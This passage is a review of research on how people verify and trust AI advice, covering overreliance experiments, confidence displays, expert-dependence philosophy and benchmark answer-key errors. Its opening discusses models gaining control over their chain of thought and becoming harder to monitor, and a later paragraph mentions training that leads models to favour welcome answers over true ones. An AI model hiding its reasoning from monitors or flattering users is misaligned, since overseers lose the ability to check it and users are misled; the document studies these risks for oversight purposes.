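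OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how much they can control what their chain of thought contains, as imperfect stand-ins for how easily an overseer could catch misbehaviour. Models reasoned better without written steps if their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Based on the results for both measures, the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

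OpenAI has already reported such a decline. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, it acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how well overseers can monitor the model's chain of thought, compared with earlier models. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that this kind of monitoring was central to the company's safety strategy and had no good substitute. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor and co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how well their models' chains of thought can be monitored.

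This trend harms checkability less than it harms faithfulness. An AI that solves a problem without writing anything down can still write a proof or a 60-step argument afterwards, and developers can train it to make that argument easier to check. The manager could go through it just as before. But because the AI wrote the argument after settling on its answer, she would learn little from it about why the AI chose that answer.

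Even when a model writes out its reasoning, customers may not see the original text. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of AI companies' oversight features, found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the hidden text's length, but not the text itself. Some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. A customer who reads a summary has to trust that it matches the written reasoning, and that the written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer.

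## What people do when checking is easy or hard

A highlighted route or a link to a source helps only people who look at it. In many experiments, people have accepted an AI's wrong answer even though an explanation beside it could have shown them the mistake. Perhaps they skip the check because it doesn't seem worth the effort. They may also be biased towards the machine's answer, or trust it for bad reasons. If effort is the main cause, making checks easier should reduce overreliance.

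### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested how people use AI advice when checking it is easy or hard, in five online studies with 731 participants. Each participant saw mazes with four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, while people in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time on their own. When the AI was wrong, someone guessing at random would pick its exit a quarter of the time.

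The mazes measured 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 cells. Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of moves ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the error.

The researchers defined overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted, and compared conditions with a statistical model. The model's estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, which the table below converts into odds ratios. For example, if half the participants accept a wrong answer when they see no path, an odds ratio of 5.7 means about 15% would accept it with the path highlighted.

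| Comparison | Maze | Odds ratio for accepting a wrong answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25×25 maze against 10×10, no path shown | – | 53 | 13 to 240 |
| No path against highlighted path | 10×10 | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No path against highlighted path | 25×25 | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| No path against highlighted path | 50×50 | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Written path against highlighted path | 25×25 | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
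| Written path against highlighted path | 50×50 | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| Bonus of 1 cent against 50 cents | 50×50 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

The highlighted path clearly helped only in the hardest mazes. In the easiest ones, people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the path, and they accepted far fewer wrong answers to begin with. For the 25×25 mazes, the researchers found no reliable effect, but the interval is wide enough to include a large one.

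A written path contains the same information as a highlighted one, but the reader has to trace it square by square. In an exploratory comparison, people with written paths accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. Having the information was therefore not enough, and the work needed to use it also mattered.

The researchers also tried to make errors impossible to miss by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong answer. That sample is small, with about three wrong answers per person, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent.

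In most of these studies, participants received $4 for about 20 minutes, however many mazes they got right. Accepting every suggestion lost them no money, so by the rule for when a check is worthwhile, a person who cared only about money should not have checked at all. The bonus study paid for correct answers. Its AI was wrong on one maze in four, slightly more often than in the other studies, so catching and correcting its errors was worth an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the high bonus and a quarter of a cent at the low one. At the basic rate of pay, those amounts correspond to about 38 seconds of work and less than a second. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was high.

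In the last study, 76 people could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for one that also showed its path. In the 25×25 mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one. Those 19 credits were worth just under two cents, but the result suggests that people notice which path takes less effort to check and will give up some money for it.

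These results come from an ideal kind of explanation, because every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible path, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer may come with a plausible explanation. The researchers had also looked for the effect in two earlier preregistered studies, which used questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early because the effect did not seem large. They think people could skim even the longer passages so easily that highlighting the answer saved them little work. Many participants reported skimming, but the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so the two studies lend their theory little support.

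### Fok and Weld's table of earlier studies

Fok and Weld reached a similar conclusion by comparing published experiments. Their table covers 29 cases, each one task in one study, and records whether the AI's explanation allowed people to verify the answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Explanations allowed verification in five cases, and in all five the team did better than either member alone. The team did so in only three of the other 24 cases. In those three, it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

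The chance of picking exactly the five successes by drawing five of the 29 rows at random is about one in 119,000. But Fok and Weld labelled the studies themselves, when they could already see the results.

Some of the table's labels could reasonably have been different. A written rationale for a trivia answer is labeled as allowing a check, while one for a multiple-choice question about a long document is not. Yet a rationale for a similar kind of question is labeled as allowing a check in another study, where people could question the AI about it. There may be good reasons for each decision, but someone who knows a study's result can usually find a reason for the label that fits it. Raters who hadn't seen the results could have applied the labels, or researchers could have timed how long people took to confirm an answer with and without the explanation.

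The failures and successes also involve different tasks. About half the failures involve predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or what an apartment will sell for, which people can't verify from the facts on the screen. Four of the five successes involve answering questions, and the fifth is the maze study. People may have done well in those five because of the task rather than the explanation. The maze experiments are better evidence on this point because the researchers changed how hard it was to check while keeping the task the same.

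### Automation bias, anchoring and trust

Before the maze studies, researchers mostly blamed overreliance on bias or misplaced trust. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically, even when it is wrong. *Anchoring* occurs when a person's judgment stays too close to the first answer she sees, even after she thinks the question through. An explanation could strengthen this effect if she reads it before forming her own view.

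Explanations may also raise trust regardless of their quality. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Malin Eiband and others, in which explanations with no useful content raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. They compare this result to an older finding that people are more willing to let someone use a photocopier if the request includes a reason, even an empty one like "because I have to make copies".

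With the blue path, the display pointed out the AI's error, and people rejected the answer. This result casts doubt on the claim in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, an earlier paper on the maze work (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), that people accept an AI's answer even when its explanation makes clear that the answer is wrong. A highlighted path through a wall also shows that the answer is wrong, but a person has to find the crossing in a maze of 2,500 cells.

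The written paths did not seem to increase overreliance, which is some evidence against the idea that any explanation raises trust. But the researchers had deliberately removed features that might affect trust. They gave the AI no name, called its answers "suggestions" and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Explanations may have a more noticeable effect on trust when they come from a fluent chatbot with a name and a famous brand. The maze studies also cannot rule out anchoring, because participants always saw the suggestion along with the maze.

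Another experiment showed by accident that people will check an AI's answers when they can earn money by doing so. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) asked participants to bet on whether an AI's answers were right. They first tried real trivia questions, but participants looked up the answers to win more money, so the researchers switched to questions about invented events.

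People may skip checks because checking is hard or because they trust the AI too much. These explanations overlap, since someone who overestimates an AI's reliability will underestimate how useful a check is. Making the check easier would help this person, and so would giving them a better idea of the AI's reliability.

### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that interrupts users before they can accept an AI's advice. It may require them to give their own answer first or make them wait for the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such features on decisions about nutrition in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations with these features than when the AI's advice came only with an explanation.

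According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the features also made people follow the AI less when it was right. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose designs by user ratings would probably drop the most effective one. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, also benefited more than others.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these features work by making it slower or harder to rely on the AI. If a user has to wait ten seconds anyway, she saves less time by not thinking. But she learns nothing from the delay about where to look for a mistake.

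Leaving out part of the explanation is a gentler way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. They received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none. The partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. This fits Fok and Weld's guess that a drawing of 90% of a route could still be useful.

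Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the few interventions that improved appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Explanations that showed similar examples or the features that most influenced the AI had no effect. Twenty of the experiments used novices and seven used a simulated AI, so it is unclear how well these findings apply to professionals who use real systems in their own field.

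Results with language models are less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public or their staff. In one 2025 study, Jessica Bo and colleagues gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some settings, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, they even became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model.

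### Showing the AI's confidence

Unlike a forced pause, a confidence score seems to hint at which answers to doubt. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% alone.

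On eight puzzles, the advice was labelled high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw it. On seven others, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only two points.

People largely followed the confidence labels. The researchers measured automation bias by comparing how often people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one with how often they kept it. Their index was 0.46 when the wrong advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. People made the opposite mistake when right advice came with low confidence, keeping their own wrong answer more often than they switched. When right advice came with high confidence, they usually switched.

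Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated the advice as less useful in those cases. But the ratings differed by only 0.12 on a four-point scale, and people could have lowered theirs because they saw that an answer was wrong. The good and bad labels also appeared on different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so the puzzles themselves could explain some of the gap in accuracy.

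The experiment suggests that how useful a confidence display is depends on how accurate the confidence is. This is a problem for chatbots, whose stated confidence tends to be too high, especially on hard questions. A user who sees "95% sure" beside a wrong answer may be less likely to check it than if she had seen no figure.

Misleading confidence scores can also make people worse at judging an AI's answers even after the scores become reliable again. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, participants judged 60 answers and could bet up to 10 cents on each judgment. After the first ten questions, one group saw five confidently wrong answers, followed by 45 questions on which the AI's confidence was again a good guide. On those 45 questions, they bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw misleading scores. They judged the AI correctly 78% of the time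 instead of 89%, and earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2.

Five right answers with low confidence lowered people's stakes less, but still reduced earnings to 4.2 cents. In another test with nine confidently wrong answers, earnings fell to 2.9 cents. Lowering stakes was a reasonable response to a run of bad confidence scores, but people kept their stakes low after the scores had become useful again.

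### Adapting help to the user's trust

People may need different help at moments when they trust an AI too much than at moments when they trust it too little. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed a series of 30 patients from written symptoms. After making a first diagnosis, they saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence and could revise their diagnosis. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI.

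In the study, when doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The figures pool decisions from different doctors, so trust may not be the only cause of these differences. For instance, doctors who trusted the AI more may also have been less sure of their own diagnoses.

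The researchers then adapted the AI's behaviour to the trust that people reported. When trust was below 5 out of 10, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When it was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. In a test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, laypeople answered school science questions with or without this adaptation:

| | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
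| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Each condition had only 30 people, and the model is a small one from 2024. Still, the result agrees with the researchers' larger set of tests with a simulated AI. In those tests, giving reasons every time worked less well than giving them only when trust was low, and giving them every time lowered the doctors' accuracy. Making people wait ten seconds before they could accept an answer reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing a "thinking" message from the AI for ten seconds did not help when trust was low.

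An ordinary chatbot would have trouble doing the same, because its users don't rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of the interaction, but their best estimate was only moderately correlated with participants' ratings, and none of their methods was good at spotting moments of very high or low trust. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which people seeking advice rarely do.

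The researchers acknowledge that high trust is not always a mistake, since the AI may be much more accurate than the user. They also warn against using such methods to manipulate people. A company could give users extra arguments when they doubted its product and leave out the counterarguments when they trusted it too much.

### Warnings, source links and known weak points

Most chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that the evidence for such warnings was weak and mixed. In a 2026 randomised trial by Yavuz Selim Kıyak and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not affect whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In a 2025 study by Emily Spearing and colleagues, warning people about AI as a source of information lowered their general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims written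 by AI.

Even a warning that people took to heart might not help much, because it gives no clue about which answers are wrong.

People may not find a correct answer even when it is available elsewhere. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was on another part of the same website.

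Links to sources work better than explanations, probably because they make answers easier to check. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested both in a large preregistered experiment in 2025. Explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when they had links to sources or when an explanation contradicted itself. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it any easier to judge. These results support both the maze researchers' argument about the effort of checking and the older worry that explanations raise trust whether or not the answer is right.

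*VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers in food science, points out that users may have to review many sources to check an answer, even when it has citations. It also cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs (networks of facts) put too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of fact-checking, notes that explanations sometimes help people use AI more efficiently and sometimes increase overreliance.

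Users can also learn where an AI tends to fail. In 2023, Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong gave people descriptions of an AI's typical failures in tasks from three domains. The descriptions helped people detect the AI's errors and rely on it more appropriately. With such a description, people can focus their checking on the answers most likely to be wrong, which a general warning doesn't let them do.

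However, somebody first has to find the weak points. This is easier for a system with one narrow task than for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, and a new version may fail in different places. Blanchard and colleagues also found no study that compared riskier and safer subjects within the same experiment, so it is unknown whether people check a chatbot's medical advice more carefully than its film recommendations, although many would expect them to.

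### Whether people check chatbots at all

Most of these experiments infer checking from people's final answers. Blanchard and colleagues' table marks all 18 studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification. Someone who rejects a wrong answer may have checked it or simply disliked it, and someone who accepts one may have checked it and missed the error.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment that logs the web pages participants visit while they answer questions with a chatbot's help. The logs show how often participants check the chatbot's answers and whether they search the web or ask another AI. The paper cites an earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that people seek outside confirmation less often when they use AI.

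In another 2026 study, Chang Liu and colleagues planted false information in a language model's answers and recorded how 77 people used the model for quizzes, summaries and travel plans. The people who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and did not read the task carefully. They also accepted some of the false information after hesitating over it, so they seem to have doubted it and then let the doubt go. A simple version of the cost account, in which people either check an answer or never think to doubt it, does not easily explain this.

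People's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they were careful enough. In a 2025 study by Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues, people choosing a car preferred searching with a language model to ordinary web search, even when using the model led to less accurate decisions.

Better checking would not solve every problem people have with chatbots. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify relevant conditions and decide what to do. Some could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no more often than people who used whatever resources they normally would. Most of the gap must therefore have arisen in the conversation. A person may have left out a symptom the model needed, or failed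 to recognise the useful part of its reply.

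## Judging an adviser who knows more than you

Every check described so far needs someone able to carry it out. The manager of the water supply can confirm the population sum, but she would need years of studying hydrology to tell whether a model of groundwater flow is sound. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that believing an expert in such a case can be rational. He listed things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence takes special training to obtain.

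Hardwig holds that if a layperson has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, then she has good reasons to believe it, even if she could not follow the expert's reasons. Otherwise, the growth of knowledge would make people less rational, since each of them could check a smaller share of what their society knows. A person who insisted on thinking everything through for herself would end up with cruder beliefs than one who deferred. Scientists also defer to one another. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

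He adds that a chain of such appeals has to end with someone who has the evidence. With an AI adviser, it is often unclear whether anyone does. When the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* cited decisions that an AI system had made up, nobody at the end of the chain had read them. The manager therefore needs some reason to think that real work went into the AI's answer.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what such reasons could be when a novice hears two supposed experts disagree. Suppose the AI says the town's reservoir is large enough and a consulting engineer says it isn't. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the manager could use: the arguments each side offers, agreement from other experts, appraisals by those who certify experts, each side's interests and biases, and each side's track record.

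### A convincing argument

Goldman calls a statement *exoteric* if a novice can check it and *esoteric* if she can't. The town's population is exoteric for the manager. The groundwater model and how strongly it supports the conclusion are both esoteric. She can still watch how the two sides argue. If the AI answers each of the engineer's objections and the engineer has no reply to the AI's, Goldman thinks she has some evidence that the AI knows more, even though she can't judge the answers themselves. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge. Levy (2024) goes further in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, where he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time in disputes like the one over climate change, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

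Being convinced is even weaker evidence that an adviser is right when the adviser is a highly persuasive AI. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. Suppose the manager starts at even odds that her adviser is right, and an ordinary consultant would convince her 90% of the time when he is right and 30% of the time when he is wrong. If he convinces her, the ratio is 3 and her confidence should rise to 75%. If an AI would convince her 90% of the time when it is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong, the ratio is about 1.06 and her confidence should rise only to 51%.

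This can happen even with an honest AI that is rarely wrong, as long as its wrong answers sound about as good as its right ones. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment were already partly in this position, since they grew more confident when explanations were longer but no better at spotting errors.

To test how far she should trust her own conviction, the manager can ask the AI, in a fresh conversation, for the best case that the reservoir is too small. If that case convinces her just as well, she learned little from being convinced the first time. The parts of the argument she can check for herself are still useful evidence, however persuasive the AI is.

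### Agreement between models

She might also put the question to several AI models and find that they all say "yes". Goldman explains when such agreement counts, using a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let *H* be the claim that the reservoir is large enough, *X* the event that one adviser says so, and *Y* the event that another does. The likelihood ratio for both answers together is

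[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)].

The left-hand ratio is the weight of *X* alone, and the right-hand ratio is the weight *Y* adds. If *Y* comes from a blind follower, both probabilities on the right are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the follower adds nothing. A follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, also adds nothing, since 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. An extra opinion adds weight only if it is more likely to agree with the guru when he is right than when he is wrong.

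Suppose each of three models is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions like the manager's, and she again starts at even odds. What their agreement is worth depends on how their errors are related:

| Relation between the models | One "yes" | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Partly shared errors | 80% | 83% | 85% |
| Copies of one model | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, each added model agrees with the earlier ones 95% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. A "no" from a second such model would still be useful, because it would bring the manager's confidence back down to 50%, just as an independent model's "no" would. But she would get a "no" only 8% of the time, compared with 32% if the errors were independent.

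The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts to be independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field are too often influenced by the same third party. His reply is even stronger for AI models, since developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on text that other models wrote. Researchers would still have to measure how many errors any two models share, and the number may differ between fields such as hydrology and tax law.

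Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can count as further evidence. She may reach her view from separate evidence, or she may look for faults in the first expert's reasons and find none that hold up. The manager would therefore learn more by consulting a hydrologist who works from the river records, or by using a model to try to refute the AI's argument, than by asking three more chatbots her original question. Nguyen notes in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have both challenged Goldman's doubts about relying on the number of experts who agree.

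### Credentials, and answer keys that are wrong

A novice can tell from a degree or licence that established experts have examined someone and approved. AI models have test scores instead. With a score, the manager doesn't have to grade the AI herself, but someone has to know the right answers, and that is becoming difficult when testing the strongest models.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 right in a single run, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. Its score looked lower at first because several more of its answers differed from the specialists' solutions. When the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their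 own work, and in every such case the model's answer was correct.

An examiner who trusts an answer key that is less accurate than the model can end up marking the model down mostly for the key's mistakes. Suppose the model is right on 98% of problems and the key on 90%, and their errors are independent and never produce the same wrong number. They will disagree on about 12% of problems, and in 83% of those disagreements the model is right and the key is wrong.

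*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in older tests. Experts re-examined 98 physics questions where a model's answer had been marked wrong. They attributed 86 of these results to errors in the test, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Of another 50 questions, written by condensed matter experts, 30 contained errors.

Re-examining disagreements cannot reveal a mistake that the model and the answer key share. In Chandra and colleagues' test, few such mistakes probably arose by chance, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. But some of the specialists used AI tools to work out their solutions, which makes a shared mistake more plausible.

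Some tests use another AI model as the judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) ran one such judge twice on the same pair of models, changing nothing, and 21.2% of its verdicts on individual questions changed. The two models were closely matched, so verdicts would probably be steadier for a less even pair. A test score is still useful evidence about an AI adviser, and better evidence than the adviser's manner. But the manager has to trust whoever wrote the answer key, and a low score on very hard questions may be due to errors in the key.

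### Motives and past results

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Someone who knows nothing about cancer can use that difference to judge how far to trust a report. Hardwig thinks suspicions of bias matter more to laypeople than to an expert's colleagues, who can test a biased argument on its merits.

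An AI model earns no fees, but its developer profits when people keep using it, and training that rewards answers people like can lead the model to favour welcome answers over true ones. The manager can find out who sells the model but not much about what its training rewarded. The engineer may also have something to gain, if he hopes to design the new reservoir. When both sides have such motives, knowing about them gives her reasons to doubt both but not a way to decide whom to believe.

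The manager can test an AI for bias in one way that wouldn't work on a human engineer, who would remember what she had said the day before. She can open a new conversation, write as though she hoped to build a second reservoir, and see whether the answer changes.

Goldman thinks that an adviser's track record may be a novice's best evidence. The novice can sometimes score it without expertise, because a statement that only experts can assess (an "esoteric" one) can later become one that anyone can check ("exoteric"). In 2000, only someone who knew astronomy could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. Someone who keeps making such statements and keeps being right must have some way of knowing that others lack, particularly if each question had thousands of possible answers.

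Nguyen calls a field *obvious* if outsiders can see whether its experts succeed. He can't assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so he has reason to trust the profession and the licences it issues. Outsiders can also have reason to trust a field with no visible successes of its own if a field that has them relies on it. For example, nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can tell that a reactor works.

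This evidence carries over to AI advisers better than any other on Goldman's list, because a tester can put thousands of settled questions to a model, far more than most consultants answer in a career. Statistical methods can be used to work out how many are needed to support a given level of trust. The record also has to cover the skill the adviser is being trusted for. Levy observes that if new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, code that runs shows that an AI can write code, but not that the program needed the change. The manager won't be able to check the answer to her own question for 30 years, but she could ask how well the model forecasts water use in towns where the outcome is already known, provided the outcome was not in its training data.

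### Whether a novice can use this evidence

Levy's main objection is that novices lack the expertise to use Goldman's evidence well. To tell whether a group of scientists agree for good reasons, a novice would have to know how much they ought to rely on one another. Every scientist relies on colleagues for most of what she accepts, and the right amount of reliance differs between fields. To weigh motives, the novice would have to know whether a research grant distorts a scientist's judgment as much as an oil company's money does. Philosophers say that an expert who settles questions in someone else's field is *trespassing*, and they regard the results as unreliable. Levy thinks that a novice who decides between experts is doing much the same, with less knowledge.

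Levy accepts that people use these kinds of evidence, but thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a dissident institute will trust its prizewinners. Both have checked credentials, so reminding them to check more carefully would change nothing. Levy would therefore rather improve the signals that reach novices than instruct the novices. He compares this with the trade associations and regulations that took over when buyers could no longer know every seller personally.

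His argument is strongest for the disputes he has in mind, which persist because both sides have people with good credentials and good arguments, and sometimes financial backing. He remarks that if track records could settle these disputes, they would have done so already. But most questions people ask an AI are not like this. If a chatbot suggests a way to start a car and the car starts, the owner can tell that the advice worked without any mechanical expertise.

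Nguyen worries about the opposite kind of field, where outsiders can't see success and no one in a neighbouring field vouches for it. He calls such fields *cognitive islands* and thinks morality and art are likely examples. In such a field, only someone with good judgment can recognise it in others. A person whose moral views are somewhat mistaken will tend to choose advisers who share the fault, and whose advice then makes it worse. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber* and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor malicious.

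He doesn't conclude that advice is useless there, since most people have some moral judgment to start from. One of his examples is an academic adviser who keeps challenging a person's considered views with arguments she comes to find better than her own. She has reason to think this adviser has better judgment than she does. With a highly persuasive AI, however, she might come to find the arguments better whether they were or not. The woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home could be talked into either choice and feel each time that she had learned something. An AI that adapts to her views would create the other danger, because its agreement would only repeat her own opinion.

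### Advice from something that cannot answer for it

Another objection applies even if the novice reads all the evidence correctly. Hardwig's 99 physicists relied on colleagues whose work they couldn't check, but a colleague who faked data would have risked their career. Inkeri Koskinen, in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024), starts from the widely held view that science needs this kind of trust, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. AI systems can't be held accountable, so on this view scientists have no proper basis for their current dependence on systems whose workings they can't inspect.

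One reply is that people can be held responsible for an AI's advice, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's. This helps if the person responsible could have found the error. An engineer who recalculates the loads before signing an AI's design is vouching for it from his own knowledge. If he signs without understanding the design, the town can sue him if it fails, but has no more reason than before to think it is right.

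Another reply is that people rely on thermometers without holding them accountable. They can because others have tested thermometers thoroughly, and a thermometer does the same thing every time. The comparison fits an AI with one narrow task and a long record better than a chatbot that gives advice on anything. Accountability also matters less when the record is better, since it helps the novice mainly by making carelessness and deceit less likely.

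### Stability when nobody knows the truth

For many decisions there is no record to consult, because nobody ever learns which choice was right. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging such a recommendation by how well it holds up when the question varies. Their method covers choices between two options. It puts variations of the question to the model and records whether the recommendation changes. They use "warrant" for the range of situations in which a recommendation has support, and grade it by the earliest test that it fails:

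| Test | Example of a variation | Grade if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same question, ten more times | No Warrant |
| Rewording | The options in reverse order, or "worse" for "better" | No Warrant |
| Narrower case | "HR managers" for "managers" | Conditional Warrant |
| Broader or related case | "Employees" for "managers" | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that passes every test gets Strong Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc tried the method with seven models on 100 everyday and professional choices that had no answer that could easily be checked. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations got No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36. Those of Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, got No Warrant on 81 and Strong Warrant on 15.

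The repetition and rewording tests reveal unreliability that a model's stated confidence can hide. When asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one, two of the models gave their confidence as 100% but failed both tests.

A stable recommendation can still be wrong. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a "stubborn" model might earn Strong Warrant for everything it recommends, and that asking again does not remove an error the model makes every time. By Goldman's argument, another run of the same model is close to being a follower of the first, so its agreement is evidence only to the extent that the model's answers vary more when it is wrong. If its training data contained a false rainfall figure, the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

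Vardi and Sedoc could not compare the grades with the truth, so they compared them with how much people agreed on each question. For six of the seven models, people agreed significantly more where the grade was higher, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. But agreement is an imperfect measure of truth. People split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, yet both Claude models got Strong Warrant on that question.

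People can also make an AI's answers more stable without knowing whether they are better. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), AI referees ruled on 378 moves in war games. When the referees could only adjust a difficulty set by a rulebook, 2.9% to 6.1% of outcomes changed on a second run. Without the rulebook, 13.5% to 15.9% changed. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say which rulings were right.

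An adviser that changes its answer has not necessarily made an error, because a sensible adviser might pick either of two options that are almost equally good. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) tested an AI that screened job interviews and withheld its recommendation whenever equivalent answers from a candidate led to different results. Some of the withheld recommendations matched the reference judgments, and according to the study, such a rule should not be treated as a way of finding errors.

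The tests are more useful for showing a person what to find out next. Suppose the AI still answers "yes" when the manager repeats or rewords her question, but answers "no" when she specifies a drier climate. She still doesn't know whether the reservoir is large enough, but she knows to get a regional rainfall forecast before she decides.

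## Spot checks and track records

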